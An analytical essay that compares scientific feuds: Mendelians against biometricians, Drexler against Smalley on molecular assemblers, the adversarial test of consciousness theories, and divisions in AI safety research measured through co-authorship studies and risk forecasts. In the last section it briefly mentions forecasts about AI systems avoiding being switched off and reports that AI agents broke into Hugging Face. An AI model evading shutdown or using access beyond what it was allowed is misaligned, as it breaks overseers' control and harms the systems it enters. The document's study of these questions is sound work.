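William Provine's *The Origins of Theoretical Population Genetics* (1971) attributes the end of the feud mostly to evidence and mathematics. Breeders kept finding Mendel's ratios in new species. In 1909 the Swedish plant breeder Herman Nilsson-Ehle reported wheat crosses in which only about one plant in 64 had white grains, as expected if any one of three genes could make the grain red. This was direct evidence that several genes can affect one trait. Chance also plays a part in Provine's history. *Discover*, drawing on his book, describes the biometricians giving way through attrition, with Weldon's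 death as the clearest turning point.

Donald MacKenzie and Barry Barnes looked for social interests behind the feud. Pearson wanted experts to improve the population gradually through eugenics, or selective human breeding, and a theory of small differences and predictable averages suited that programme. Bateson was a cultural conservative who distrusted planned reform, and a theory of sudden jumps gave planners less to work with. This may help to explain why the two men found different ideas attractive, but it is less convincing as an explanation of who won. In the United States, as Davis points out, eugenicists helped to spread Mendelism, and Fisher supported eugenics while defending Mendel. If the same political aim could go with either theory, it can't have decided which one won.

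Kyung-Man Kim's *Explaining Scientific Consensus* (1994) gives the third explanation, that researchers below the leaders settled the feud. Pearson and Bateson had too much at stake to change sides. Younger researchers who had to make the theories work on actual mice and hens adopted Mendelism because they found it solved more of their problems. Discover's *When stupid beats smart* describes "acolyte after acolyte" leaving the biometricians. One was the American Raymond Pearl, who had worked with Pearson in London. Pearson removed him as an editor of Biometrika in 1910.

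Kim's account fits the timing best, and it doesn't really conflict with Provine's, since the converts had been looking at the evidence. But "conversion" makes the two sides sound more clearly divided than they were. According to Shan, Darbishire's four reports on his mice included some results that fitted Mendel's theory and some that didn't, and the last report drew no general conclusion about the theory. In 1905 he argued that the two theories were compatible. He also wrote a parable about the 1904 meeting, in which a young man displeases two parties of wizards by telling them that both may be right.

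### Did the hostility cost fifteen years?

George Udny Yule, a statistician who had worked for Pearson, argued in 1902 that Mendel's laws and the biometricians' law of inheritance were "perfectly consistent". He blamed much of the quarrel on Bateson's misunderstandings of Galton and Pearson. Few people on either side took up his argument for consistency, and Fisher's proof came sixteen years later. Davis concludes that the feud "arguably stalled" progress, and Provine also thought personal antagonism had held back the synthesis.

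The hostility probably caused some of the delay, but not all of it. Yule had shown that the theories might fit together, but not how many genes acting together could produce the correlations that Pearson measured. Pearson's figure of one third was a serious objection. Yule pointed out in 1906 that it depended on full dominance, but the best experimental evidence that several genes can affect one trait came later. Pearson was also less stubborn than his reputation suggests. By 1904 he had accepted Mendel's basic idea for traits that vary discontinuously, and in 1909 he suggested a synthesis himself.

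When Fisher submitted his paper to the Royal Society in 1916, the referees were Punnett and Pearson, one from each side of the feud. Punnett compared it to problems about "weightless elephants upon frictionless surfaces". Pearson thought its value depended on whether Mendelians would accept so many independent genes. Neither recognised what the paper had achieved, but neither attacked it as the work of an enemy. Fisher withdrew it, and the Royal Society of Edinburgh published it in 1918. Specialisation seems to explain the referees' reports better than resentment does, though the feud had helped to keep Punnett's biology and Pearson's mathematics apart.

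Weldon's death may have mattered more than the bad feeling. He left an unfinished book, *Theory of Inheritance*, which some historians regard as the first attempt to combine the two approaches. *‘Almost nothing is firmly established’* summarizes the historian Gregory Radick's argument that Weldon's early death allowed Bateson's simpler view of genes to prevail over one with more emphasis on context. We can't know whether Weldon would have finished the book or persuaded Bateson's followers to read it.

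### Why the geologists agreed sooner

Both feuds involved few people and real evidence, and in both the answer drew on both sides. The geologists' main advantage was a shared institution. Murchison and De la Beche had to keep facing each other at the Geological Society, and they used the same fossil experts. Bateson and Weldon could meet at the British Association, but only once a year and in front of a large audience. The biometricians' own journal published statistical work that biologists might not have accepted, but it also let them publish without persuading a Mendelian.

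The disputes also differed in how public they were. Weldon and Bateson were accusing each other of carelessness in Nature by 1895, five years before they began arguing about Mendel, so biologists already had an opinion of the person behind each new result. The geologists were just as rude, but mostly in private. Publicity can't fully explain how the feuds ended, because most biologists accepted Mendelism within a decade of a very public fight.

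Geologists could share evidence more easily than biologists could. Two geologists could stand in front of the same cliff and look for the same gap in the rock layers. Biologists could and did repeat each other's crosses, but a cross that gave Mendel's ratio did not contradict a curve of crab measurements. Each side had good evidence about a different kind of trait, and more of either side's evidence would not have reconciled them without the mathematics that connected the two kinds.

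Researchers in both fields could wait, since no disaster would follow if they took another ten years to agree. Some of the harm from their mistakes still fell on other people. Murchison persuaded the Tsar of Russia to stop drilling for coal in Silurian rock, which contained none. Mistakes about heredity affected far more people. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, before biologists had worked out how Mendel's rules applied to a trait as simple as height.

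## What do recent feuds over nanotechnology and consciousness show?

In their feud over nanotechnology, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley argued about whether a machine that nobody had built was possible. They had nothing to examine, unlike the geologists who disagreed about the Devon rocks. The field went ahead without settling their dispute. Twenty years later, rival consciousness researchers agreed on a test in advance, which Drexler and Smalley never managed to do, but they remain rivals.

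### Fingers, enzymes and conveyors

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined "molecular assemblers", tiny devices that would build objects by holding molecules in exactly the right place to react. He thought they could make almost anything without pollution, and might bring something close to immortality. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-like carbon molecules. He had campaigned for a decade for a national programme of nanotechnology research. He also expected enormous benefits from nanotechnology, but not from assemblers.

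Smalley made two objections in Scientific American in 2001. A chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so he thought an assembler would need several fingers to control them. Since the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in such a small space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that had bonded to a finger might not come off.

Drexler answered in an open letter in 2003. That December the magazine Chemical & Engineering News printed it with Smalley's reply and one further letter from each man. Baum (2003) introduced the exchange in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler accused Smalley of attacking something he had never proposed. His assemblers would hold whole molecules rather than single atoms, and a molecule's atoms already stick to their neighbours, so they need no fingers to keep them in place.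 In one of his designs, a tool pushes a small carbon-bearing molecule into a reactive spot, twists it by 90 degrees to break one bond and pulls back to break another, leaving carbon behind. Drexler pointed out that enzymes, which speed up reactions in living cells, and ribosomes, which build proteins, don't need fingers either.

Smalley wrote that assemblers that worked like enzymes would need water and so could not make steel, silicon crystals or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. If they worked without water, he argued, Drexler would have to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Smalley overstated the limits of enzymes, because chemists had been using some of them in organic solvents since the 1980s. But it was reasonable to ask what would take the place of the liquid.

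Drexler replied that his plan was mechanical, not biological. He described a factory small enough to fit on a desk, in which conveyors would carry molecules to computer-controlled positioning devices. Molecules in a liquid collide at random, but in this factory they would meet only the molecules they were supposed to react with, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected that with well-chosen ingredients the factory would perform about a million steps a second, each as reliable as a switch in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or make something else.

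In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Two molecules pushed together will react, but usually not in the way you want, because that requires all their atoms to move along a particular path. He thought only something very like an enzyme could guide them, and that without one, the list of reliable reactions would be "very, very short". He added that Drexler must implicitly agree that the idea was hopeless, since he had not provided a working strategy. That was a poor argument, because Drexler had just said the opposite.

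Smalley first objected to a machine that Drexler had not proposed, but his last objection raised a real disagreement over how many useful reactions a machine can control by position alone. Drexler relied on calculations and Smalley on a chemist's experience, and neither named a result that would change his mind. They could have listed ten reactions, for example, and agreed how many a mechanical tool would have to carry out for Drexler to be right. The tools of 2003 might not have been good enough to test them, but the list would have shown how far apart the two men were. Drexler asked twice for an independent scientific review, and Smalley ignored both requests in his letters.

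Each side thought the other had given ground. Smalley was pleased that Drexler seemed to admit fingers were impossible. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, reported that Smalley now accepted that assemblers could use something like enzymes.

### Fear of replicators

*Engines of Creation* also contained a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", which warned that self-copying assemblers and thinking machines were basic threats to life on Earth. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, spread similar fears in a *Wired* essay, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published a nanotechnology thriller, *Prey*. Smalley worried that the field would lose its public support because of this "fuzzy-minded nightmare dream".

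Smalley ended the exchange with a story about speaking to some 700 pupils near Houston. Hundreds had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Of the 30 he read, nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Thirty prize essays are a poor measure of public opinion, but they show why it mattered so much to him whether assemblers could be built, since nobody would need to fear them if they couldn't.

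Drexler thought false reassurance would fail and expose researchers to a backlash. He saw the danger as a reason for the United States and its allies to develop the technology first, much as members of Tegmark's Camp A argue about superintelligence. Drexler and Smalley therefore both had reasons to want a particular answer about chemistry, but those reasons aren't evidence of which answer is correct.

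### Who owned the word

Drexler wrote that he had introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the 1980s to describe his plan for assemblers. By 2003 people used it for so many kinds of research that he had renamed his goal "molecular manufacturing". *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the argument over what nanotechnology meant, and who could speak for it, as political, because funding, legislation and public support depended on the outcome.

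Kaplan and Radin argue that the press helped create the feud as well as reporting on it. They use the term "para-scientific media" for publications, such as Chemical & Engineering News, that explain scientific issues to a broader audience. They say these publications reduced a complicated set of uncertainties to two opposite views, represented by Drexler and Smalley. A chemist who thought that mechanical tools could control some reactions, but not enough to build a factory, would have had trouble finding a place in this debate.

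The physicist Jones (2011) argued in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that nanotechnology's rise was not really the emergence of a new scientific field. If he is right, nanotechnology researchers had less in common than geologists or geneticists did, which made control of the name more important. This boundary work was unusual because it left the man who claimed to have introduced the word outside the field.

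The dates suggest that Drexler was shut out of public funding before the 2003 exchange rather than because of it. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003), which appeared on the same day as the exchange, described American nanotechnology policy as already excluding molecular assembly. KurzweilAI was sympathetic to Drexler but had no obvious reason to get the order of events wrong. The exchange may have made the exclusion easier to defend afterwards.

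Another sympathetic account, in The New Atlantis (2004), claimed that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had in mind molecular manufacturing, not products such as stain-resistant trousers. If so, Drexler's promises helped to raise money for a field that excluded his programme. Smalley also acknowledged that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had got him started in nanotechnology.

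In research policy, the dispute came closer to what McMullin called closure than to resolution. That may have been reasonable, because a funder can turn down a project that looks remote without proving it impossible. But on Kitcher's model, even an unlikely approach may deserve a few researchers, and the argument that assemblers were impossible ruled out even those few.

### Two theories of consciousness

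Consciousness researchers have a lot of data but little agreement about what it means. More than 20 theories of how the brain produces experience still have serious supporters. Two of the most prominent are global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory.

According to workspace theory, the brain processes most information unconsciously, and we become conscious of the small part that enters a shared "workspace". The workspace broadcasts this information to other parts of the brain, which can then use it. For instance, you may not notice a humming refrigerator for hours, but once you do, you can remember the sound, complain about it or close the door. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the idea in 1988, by analogy with early AI systems in which separate programs shared information on a "blackboard". Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist at the Collège de France, later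 developed it into a theory of the brain. His version gives an important role to the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and predicts a sudden burst of activity there, called ignition, when information enters the workspace.

Giulio Tononi, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin, developed integrated information theory, or IIT, by starting with features that he thinks every experience has, such as being unified and rich in detail, and asking what kind of physical system could have them. His answer is a system whose parts affect each other so much that the whole can't be reduced to the parts. The sensors in a digital camera don't qualify, since each responds to light without affecting the others. A quantity called phi measures this integration, and in the theory, a system with more phi is more conscious. Tononi expects phi to be highest towards the back of the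 brain, where neurons form dense grids. The theory also implies that very simple systems, perhaps even plants, could be slightly conscious.

### A test that rivals designed together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term "adversarial collaboration" in the 1980s for studies that scientists with opposing views design together. He came up with the method while resolving a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). Others have since used it on subjects including consciousness and AI risk. Consciousness researchers particularly needed it. Itay Yaron, a doctoral student at Tel Aviv University, surveyed more than 400 of their experiments and found that he could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone.

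In March 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation, a private funder, helped bring 14 people to a workshop in Seattle. They included Dehaene, Tononi and Hakwan Lau, a neuroscientist who favours a third approach, higher-order theory. Discussions continued for nine months. The group never found predictions that clearly separated Lau's approach from Dehaene's, so it left higher-order theories for another project.

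The two remaining sides agreed on what each theory predicted, what would count as a failure and how to interpret it. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Neutral researchers were supposed to collect and analyse the data, but the separation was not quite complete. The consortium's own history, ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, lists Melanie Boly as both a proponent of IIT and the head of a site that recorded from patients, though other people collected the data there.

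Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in Nature, in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They recruited 256 people. They scanned 120 with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and is good at showing where activity occurs, and another 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which picks up the brain's magnetic fields and is better at showing when it occurs. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. For the fMRI and MEG groups, the researchers tuned their methods on a third of the usable data and ran the real test on the rest.

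Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like symbols for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They looked for two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. With those targets, the letters and symbols were irrelevant to the task, so the researchers could study brain activity when someone simply saw them. Every image was easy to see, so a faint image could not explain a missing signal.

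| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Prediction: best at the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex. Result: as predicted. | Prediction: in the prefrontal cortex too. Result: true of an image's category, but generally not of its orientation or identity. |
| How does activity change over time? | Prediction: it continues at the back for as long as the image does. Result: passed, although information about orientation faded early. | Prediction: a prefrontal burst when the image appears and another when it vanishes. Result: only the first burst. |
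| Which areas act together? | Prediction: lasting synchrony among visual areas at the back. Result: only brief synchrony. | Prediction: brief synchrony between visual and prefrontal areas. Result: absent at the predicted time on the agreed measure, present on another. |

Workspace theory failed most clearly in predicting a second burst of activity when an image vanishes. The person then becomes aware of a blank screen, so the workspace should update. The main analysis found no pair of bursts at any of the 655 prefrontal electrodes, although 123 of them had responded when the image appeared. It did find the pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

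IIT failed most clearly on synchrony. If seeing a face is a single integrated experience, the brain areas that register its outline and those that recognise it as a face should stay synchronised for as long as the person sees it. They stayed synchronised for less than 0.75 seconds, and at lower frequencies than the theory's supporters had predicted. But only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so this result is weaker evidence than the missing burst.

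IIT's successes are also weaker evidence than they might seem. Both sides had agreed that its prediction about location was not critical to the theory, and several other theories also place visual experience at the back of the brain. Its prediction about duration met the agreed standard because 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long an image lasted and the pattern of activity there stayed specific to what people saw. But most of the face-selective electrodes responded only briefly.

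### How the rivals read it

Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that the adversaries wouldn't change their minds. In his experience, when scientists face an inconvenient result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it. When the results came out in June 2023, Dehaene joked on stage that he had decided to follow Kahneman's advice. He was pleased that images irrelevant to the task had still set off activity in the prefrontal cortex. He later suggested that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered and they had not consciously noticed the image vanish. He also complained that IIT had faced easier tests and that nobody had tested its mathematics.

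Boly said the results supported IIT's claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. She thought the missing synchrony might be due to the small number of electrodes. The theory's supporters later conceded that they might have predicted the wrong frequency, which is a detail and not the theory's main idea.

Both explanations are possible, and experiments could test them. If participants' minds wandered, the second burst should appear when they have to report the moment an image vanishes, but researchers would then again have to separate consciousness from the task. They could test the electrode explanation more easily, by recording from more sites in the early visual areas.

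No such experiment would test either theory's central idea. As Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge, a theorist can give up a claim about where consciousness happens in the brain and keep the mathematics of phi or the concept of a workspace. They declined to name a winner and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### The pseudoscience letter

The public presentation in June 2023 had made IIT look like the winner. It took place in a New York theatre, with rock music and a rap about consciousness. A large screen showed successful predictions in green and failures in red, and IIT had more green. Megan Peters, a cognitive scientist in the audience, objected that the researchers had taken new results to journalists before independent scientists had reviewed them. She was angrier when reporters called IIT a leading or dominant theory.

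Lau, her former mentor, had further objections. In his July review for Nature, he wrote that the paper did not meaningfully test the theories, according to The New York Times (2025). He posted the review online in August, then helped to write an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. The letter appeared on 15 September with 124 signatories, Scientific American reported in *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*.

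The signatories argued that the experiment had not tested the core of IIT, and that claims such as that plants may be conscious went far beyond the evidence. They said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation. They also worried about how the theory might influence clinical and ethical decisions, according to Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023).

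Lau also thought money was part of the problem. Public agencies have spent little on consciousness research, so it depends heavily on private foundations. Christof Koch, one of IIT's best-known advocates, is chief scientist of one of these foundations. Lau told Snaprud, who wrote *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers*, that researchers promote their work to journalists, journalists exaggerate it, and the attention brings money to bad science.

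The signatories were right that the experiment had not tested the core of IIT, but it hadn't tested the core of workspace theory either, and their letter singled out IIT. The charge of pseudoscience was also oddly timed, because IIT's supporters had just committed to predictions in advance and seen one publicly fail. String theory's critics never got that much from string theorists. Lau also supported a competing approach, but that doesn't explain why more than 120 other people signed.

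Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who has criticised IIT himself, noted in Nautilus that nearly half the respondents to a survey at the field's main conference had called the theory definitely or probably promising. This suggests that the signatories did not speak for the whole field, though a survey can't show that a theory is scientific. The philosopher David Chalmers, who does not support IIT, compared the letter to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Lau, who was working in Japan, found the comparison extremely insensitive and accused Chalmers of likening junior colleagues to mass murderers.

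The philosopher Philip Goff observed in The Conversation that both sides feared for the reputation of consciousness research. The signatories thought a pseudoscientific theory would discredit the field, while their critics thought the damage would come from calling the theory pseudoscience. Some evidence supports the critics' fear. Liad Mudrik, one of the project's leaders, said that a few weeks after the letter, a neurobiologist examining one of her doctoral students began by asking why they were discussing consciousness, since he had just heard it was pseudoscience.

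Mudrik and Lau met at a conference in Tokyo in June 2024. She told him that his choice of words had affected many people. He agreed that it had done harm, but thought young researchers should know what they were getting into. He called the field "doomed" and said he was leaving it to study the biology of the brain in South Korea.

In March 2025 Lau's group, which had voted to keep the word "pseudoscience", restated its case in Nature Neuroscience. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact" and that the new article was an attempt at damage control. They described the attacks as a symptom of a crisis in the dominant view that consciousness is a kind of computation. As Merton would have expected, each side had now accused the other of a failure much larger than a wrong prediction.

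### After the test

The Nature paper appeared the following month and did not end the feud. Joel Snyder, a psychologist who supported the letter, said other theories could have generated the same predictions. Lau saw no sign that the results had affected either theory. Seth was delighted with the study, but the most he hoped for from such a collaboration was that "other people may change their minds".

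In the February 2026 lecture *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) still presented ignition as a key prediction of his theory. He has some grounds for this, because the experiment did find prefrontal activity when images appeared. He would be ignoring the result only if he kept predicting a second burst without explaining why the experiment didn't find one.

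The rivals have also kept working together. The same month, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) set out a new test of both theories in mice and non-human primates. Tononi and Lionel Naccache, Dehaene's long-time collaborator, are both co-authors. Researchers can place electrodes where they need them in animals, so the test could show whether poor electrode coverage explains the missing synchrony. IIT is also part of a separate adversarial collaboration with two other theories. Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) compare the theories in *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*.

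A later paper, *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, argues that the more important lesson of the Nature study is that a recording from one part of the brain may not distinguish between theories, because different theories can predict activity there for different reasons. On this view, more tests of the same kind would reveal more about the brain but rule out few theories.

### Exclusion and stalemate

The two feuds differed partly because Smalley could stop engaging with Drexler and lose little, since mainstream nanotechnology had laboratories and public money without Drexler. Neither Dehaene nor Tononi could shut the other out, and a foundation was offering to pay for a joint test. Excluding Drexler's programme did not show how many reactions a machine can control by position. The consciousness experiment took seven years and neither side changed its mind, but anyone who defends either theory now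 has to explain a specific failure.

The consciousness researchers could have made their test results harder to explain away. They had agreed which predictions mattered most, but had no formula for combining successes and failures across different kinds of recording. They could also have dealt with some excuses beforehand, such as having too few electrodes in the early visual areas, because the number of electrodes did not depend on what they recorded. If the two sides had set a minimum number in advance, IIT's supporters would have had to either call the test inadequate before they knew the result or accept the result when it went against them.

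## Have the camps in AI safety hardened?

The rival consciousness researchers at least left a public record of which predictions had failed, but the quarrels in AI safety have no such record. Researchers have counted how often people in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together, and have watched what happens when forecasters argue about AI risk for weeks. Most of this evidence concerns how safety researchers get on with people outside their field. There are hardly any figures on the quarrel within the field between Max Tegmark's Camp A and Camp B.

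### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call the divide between safety and ethics a schism. They collected 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025, and searched them for 114 phrases typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research, such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then discarded irrelevant papers, which left 6,442.

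A paper's score is the number of safety phrases it matches divided by the total it matches from both lists. Papers that score 1 count as safety, papers that score 0 count as ethics, and the rest are mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then linked coauthors, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection.

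Of these links, 83.1 per cent joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent.

If two groups are about the same size and people choose co-authors without regard to group, roughly half the links will join members of the same group. So 83.1 per cent looks very high, and Roytburg and Miller confirmed that it was well above what they got by shuffling the labels among authors. But the labels come from the same papers as the links, which makes some co-authors' labels match automatically. Suppose a field has no camps. Everyone writes three papers with random colleagues, each paper is equally likely to be about safety or ethics, and we label people by the subject of most of their papers. If two people wrote a safety paper together,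 each needs only one more among their other two papers to count as a safety researcher, so each has a 75 per cent chance. They end up with the same label 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²), even though they chose each other at random. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so a network can have more links within groups than the shuffled version even if the field has no camps.

Some of the rest probably comes from specialisation. People who study different things rarely write papers together, even if they like each other. A fairer test would compare safety and ethics with two specialities that have never quarrelled, such as machine translation and image recognition.

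Of the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in this supposedly split field, 51 per cent are mixed, meaning they have used the vocabulary of both sides. The three homophily figures are exactly consistent if every author belongs to one side or the other, so the calculation apparently put mixed authors on the side they leaned towards. We shouldn't read too much into the 51 per cent, because someone with nine papers on reward hacking and one on algorithmic bias counts as mixed, and a single paper on AI transparency can match both lists.

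Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two communities. In their abstract they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but in their results table the finding is about authors. Of the shortest co-author chains from each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, 88.1 per cent pass through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4 per cent, so this is mostly what happens in any network where a few people write a great many papers. Removing the 400 best-connected authors, about 9 per cent of the total, raised homophily to 90.7 per cent, so the links between the communities do depend on these authors, though many of the links within each community do too.

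Another of their results hardly suggests a schism. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels are assigned at random. But such chains connect only 15.0 per cent of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers.

Safety and ethics researchers seem divided, but "schism" goes too far because they still share venues. Only 1,461 of the papers came from the three specialist conferences, so at least half of the ethics papers must have appeared at general conferences that also publish safety research. The two groups also share some collaborators, though fewer than expected by chance. The study did not measure whether they accept each other's standards of evidence. It used co-authorship because citations are hard to interpret, but people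 can learn from work by someone they would never write with.

The study also can't show whether the divide has hardened, because it treats six years as a single period. Roytburg and Miller have since published their data and code, so someone could repeat the analysis year by year. That would still miss the feud of 2026, because a MIRI researcher who wants a ban on superintelligence and an Anthropic researcher who helps build advanced AI would both count as safety researchers. They might not appear at all, since the study covers conference papers and much of their argument takes place in blog posts and company reports.

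### Eight weeks of argument

Entrenched people no longer respond to each other's arguments, so a more direct test is to have them argue and see who changes their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, did this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events, and the other two were experts.

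Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Both groups had to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

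| Median estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's estimate started at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. The debate did not cause all of this small change. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

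The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and they still disagreed. Merton would have expected each side to be arguing against a caricature of the other's views.

They also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent and thinks a certain event has a 20 per cent chance of happening. This person would lower the estimate to 6.2 per cent if the event happened and raise it to 29.7 per cent if it didn't. The best question for bringing the sides together was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own, including avoiding being switched off. On average, the answer should narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, leaving about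 95 per cent of their disagreement.

Much of the disagreement was about timing and severity. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including very low human well-being, the sceptics' median estimate was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40 per cent. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and had more faith in long theoretical arguments. The sceptics still took the risk seriously, and one wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying and a 25 per cent chance were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policies.

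One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute reasons that if people you trust change their minds, they have probably learned something important. This is sensible for each person, but if everyone waits for their own side to move first, both sides may be slow to react to evidence, much as in O'Connor and Weatherall's model of distrust.

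*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it first appears. The institute had picked people because they disagreed strongly, and adversarial collaborations seldom convert anyone. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such collaborations. About 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

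Neither group's forecasting record gave the other good reason to defer. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, describe a larger tournament in 2022, in which four months of discussion also failed to bring the views of specialists and superforecasters much closer. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been about equally accurate on them.

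### Newer forecasts

Estimates made since 2023 suggest that at least some groups have moved closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. For its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters were asked again, after about nine months, how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them roughly halved. Most individual answers changed little, with 74 per cent staying within one point of the first.

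The next survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), ran from 19 May to 10 June. Respondents estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Hadshar reported that the corresponding medians in the 2022 tournament were 12 per cent for AI experts and 2.13 per cent for superforecasters. The lower expert figures do not necessarily mean that experts have become less worried, because the newer panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI specialists, and its estimates are conditional on the pace of progress. These figures also can't be compared with those from 2023, which were about a much worse disaster.

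The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. They gave it a 70 per cent chance, compared with the experts' 62 per cent. All these answers came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for camps among AI experts more generally. The survey went to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 replied. Field found two views of AI, one that it is a tool people can control and the other that it is likely to become an agent they can't. People who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think we could always switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated.

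These are clusters of opinions, not necessarily of people. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread along a line between the two views, with most somewhere in the middle. On several statements, the average academic's answer was near the middle, and 77 per cent of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field suspects that sceptics are often unfamiliar with safety research. Only 15 per cent of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But this may be because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field also gave participants a short passage to read, and even those who read an emotional warning about AI hardly changed their answers. A few minutes' reading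 is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need better information.

The survey can't measure divisions inside AI safety because only about 9 per cent of respondents, ten people at most, were safety researchers, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme.

A much larger survey suggests that the argument over extinction interests only a minority of AI researchers. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. When asked what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 per cent. This doesn't contradict Field's result, because someone can worry about extinction and worry more about fraud. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers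 concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the share naming existential risk was about the same in universities and companies. That is one of the few comparisons by employer, but it covers AI researchers in general and is two years old.

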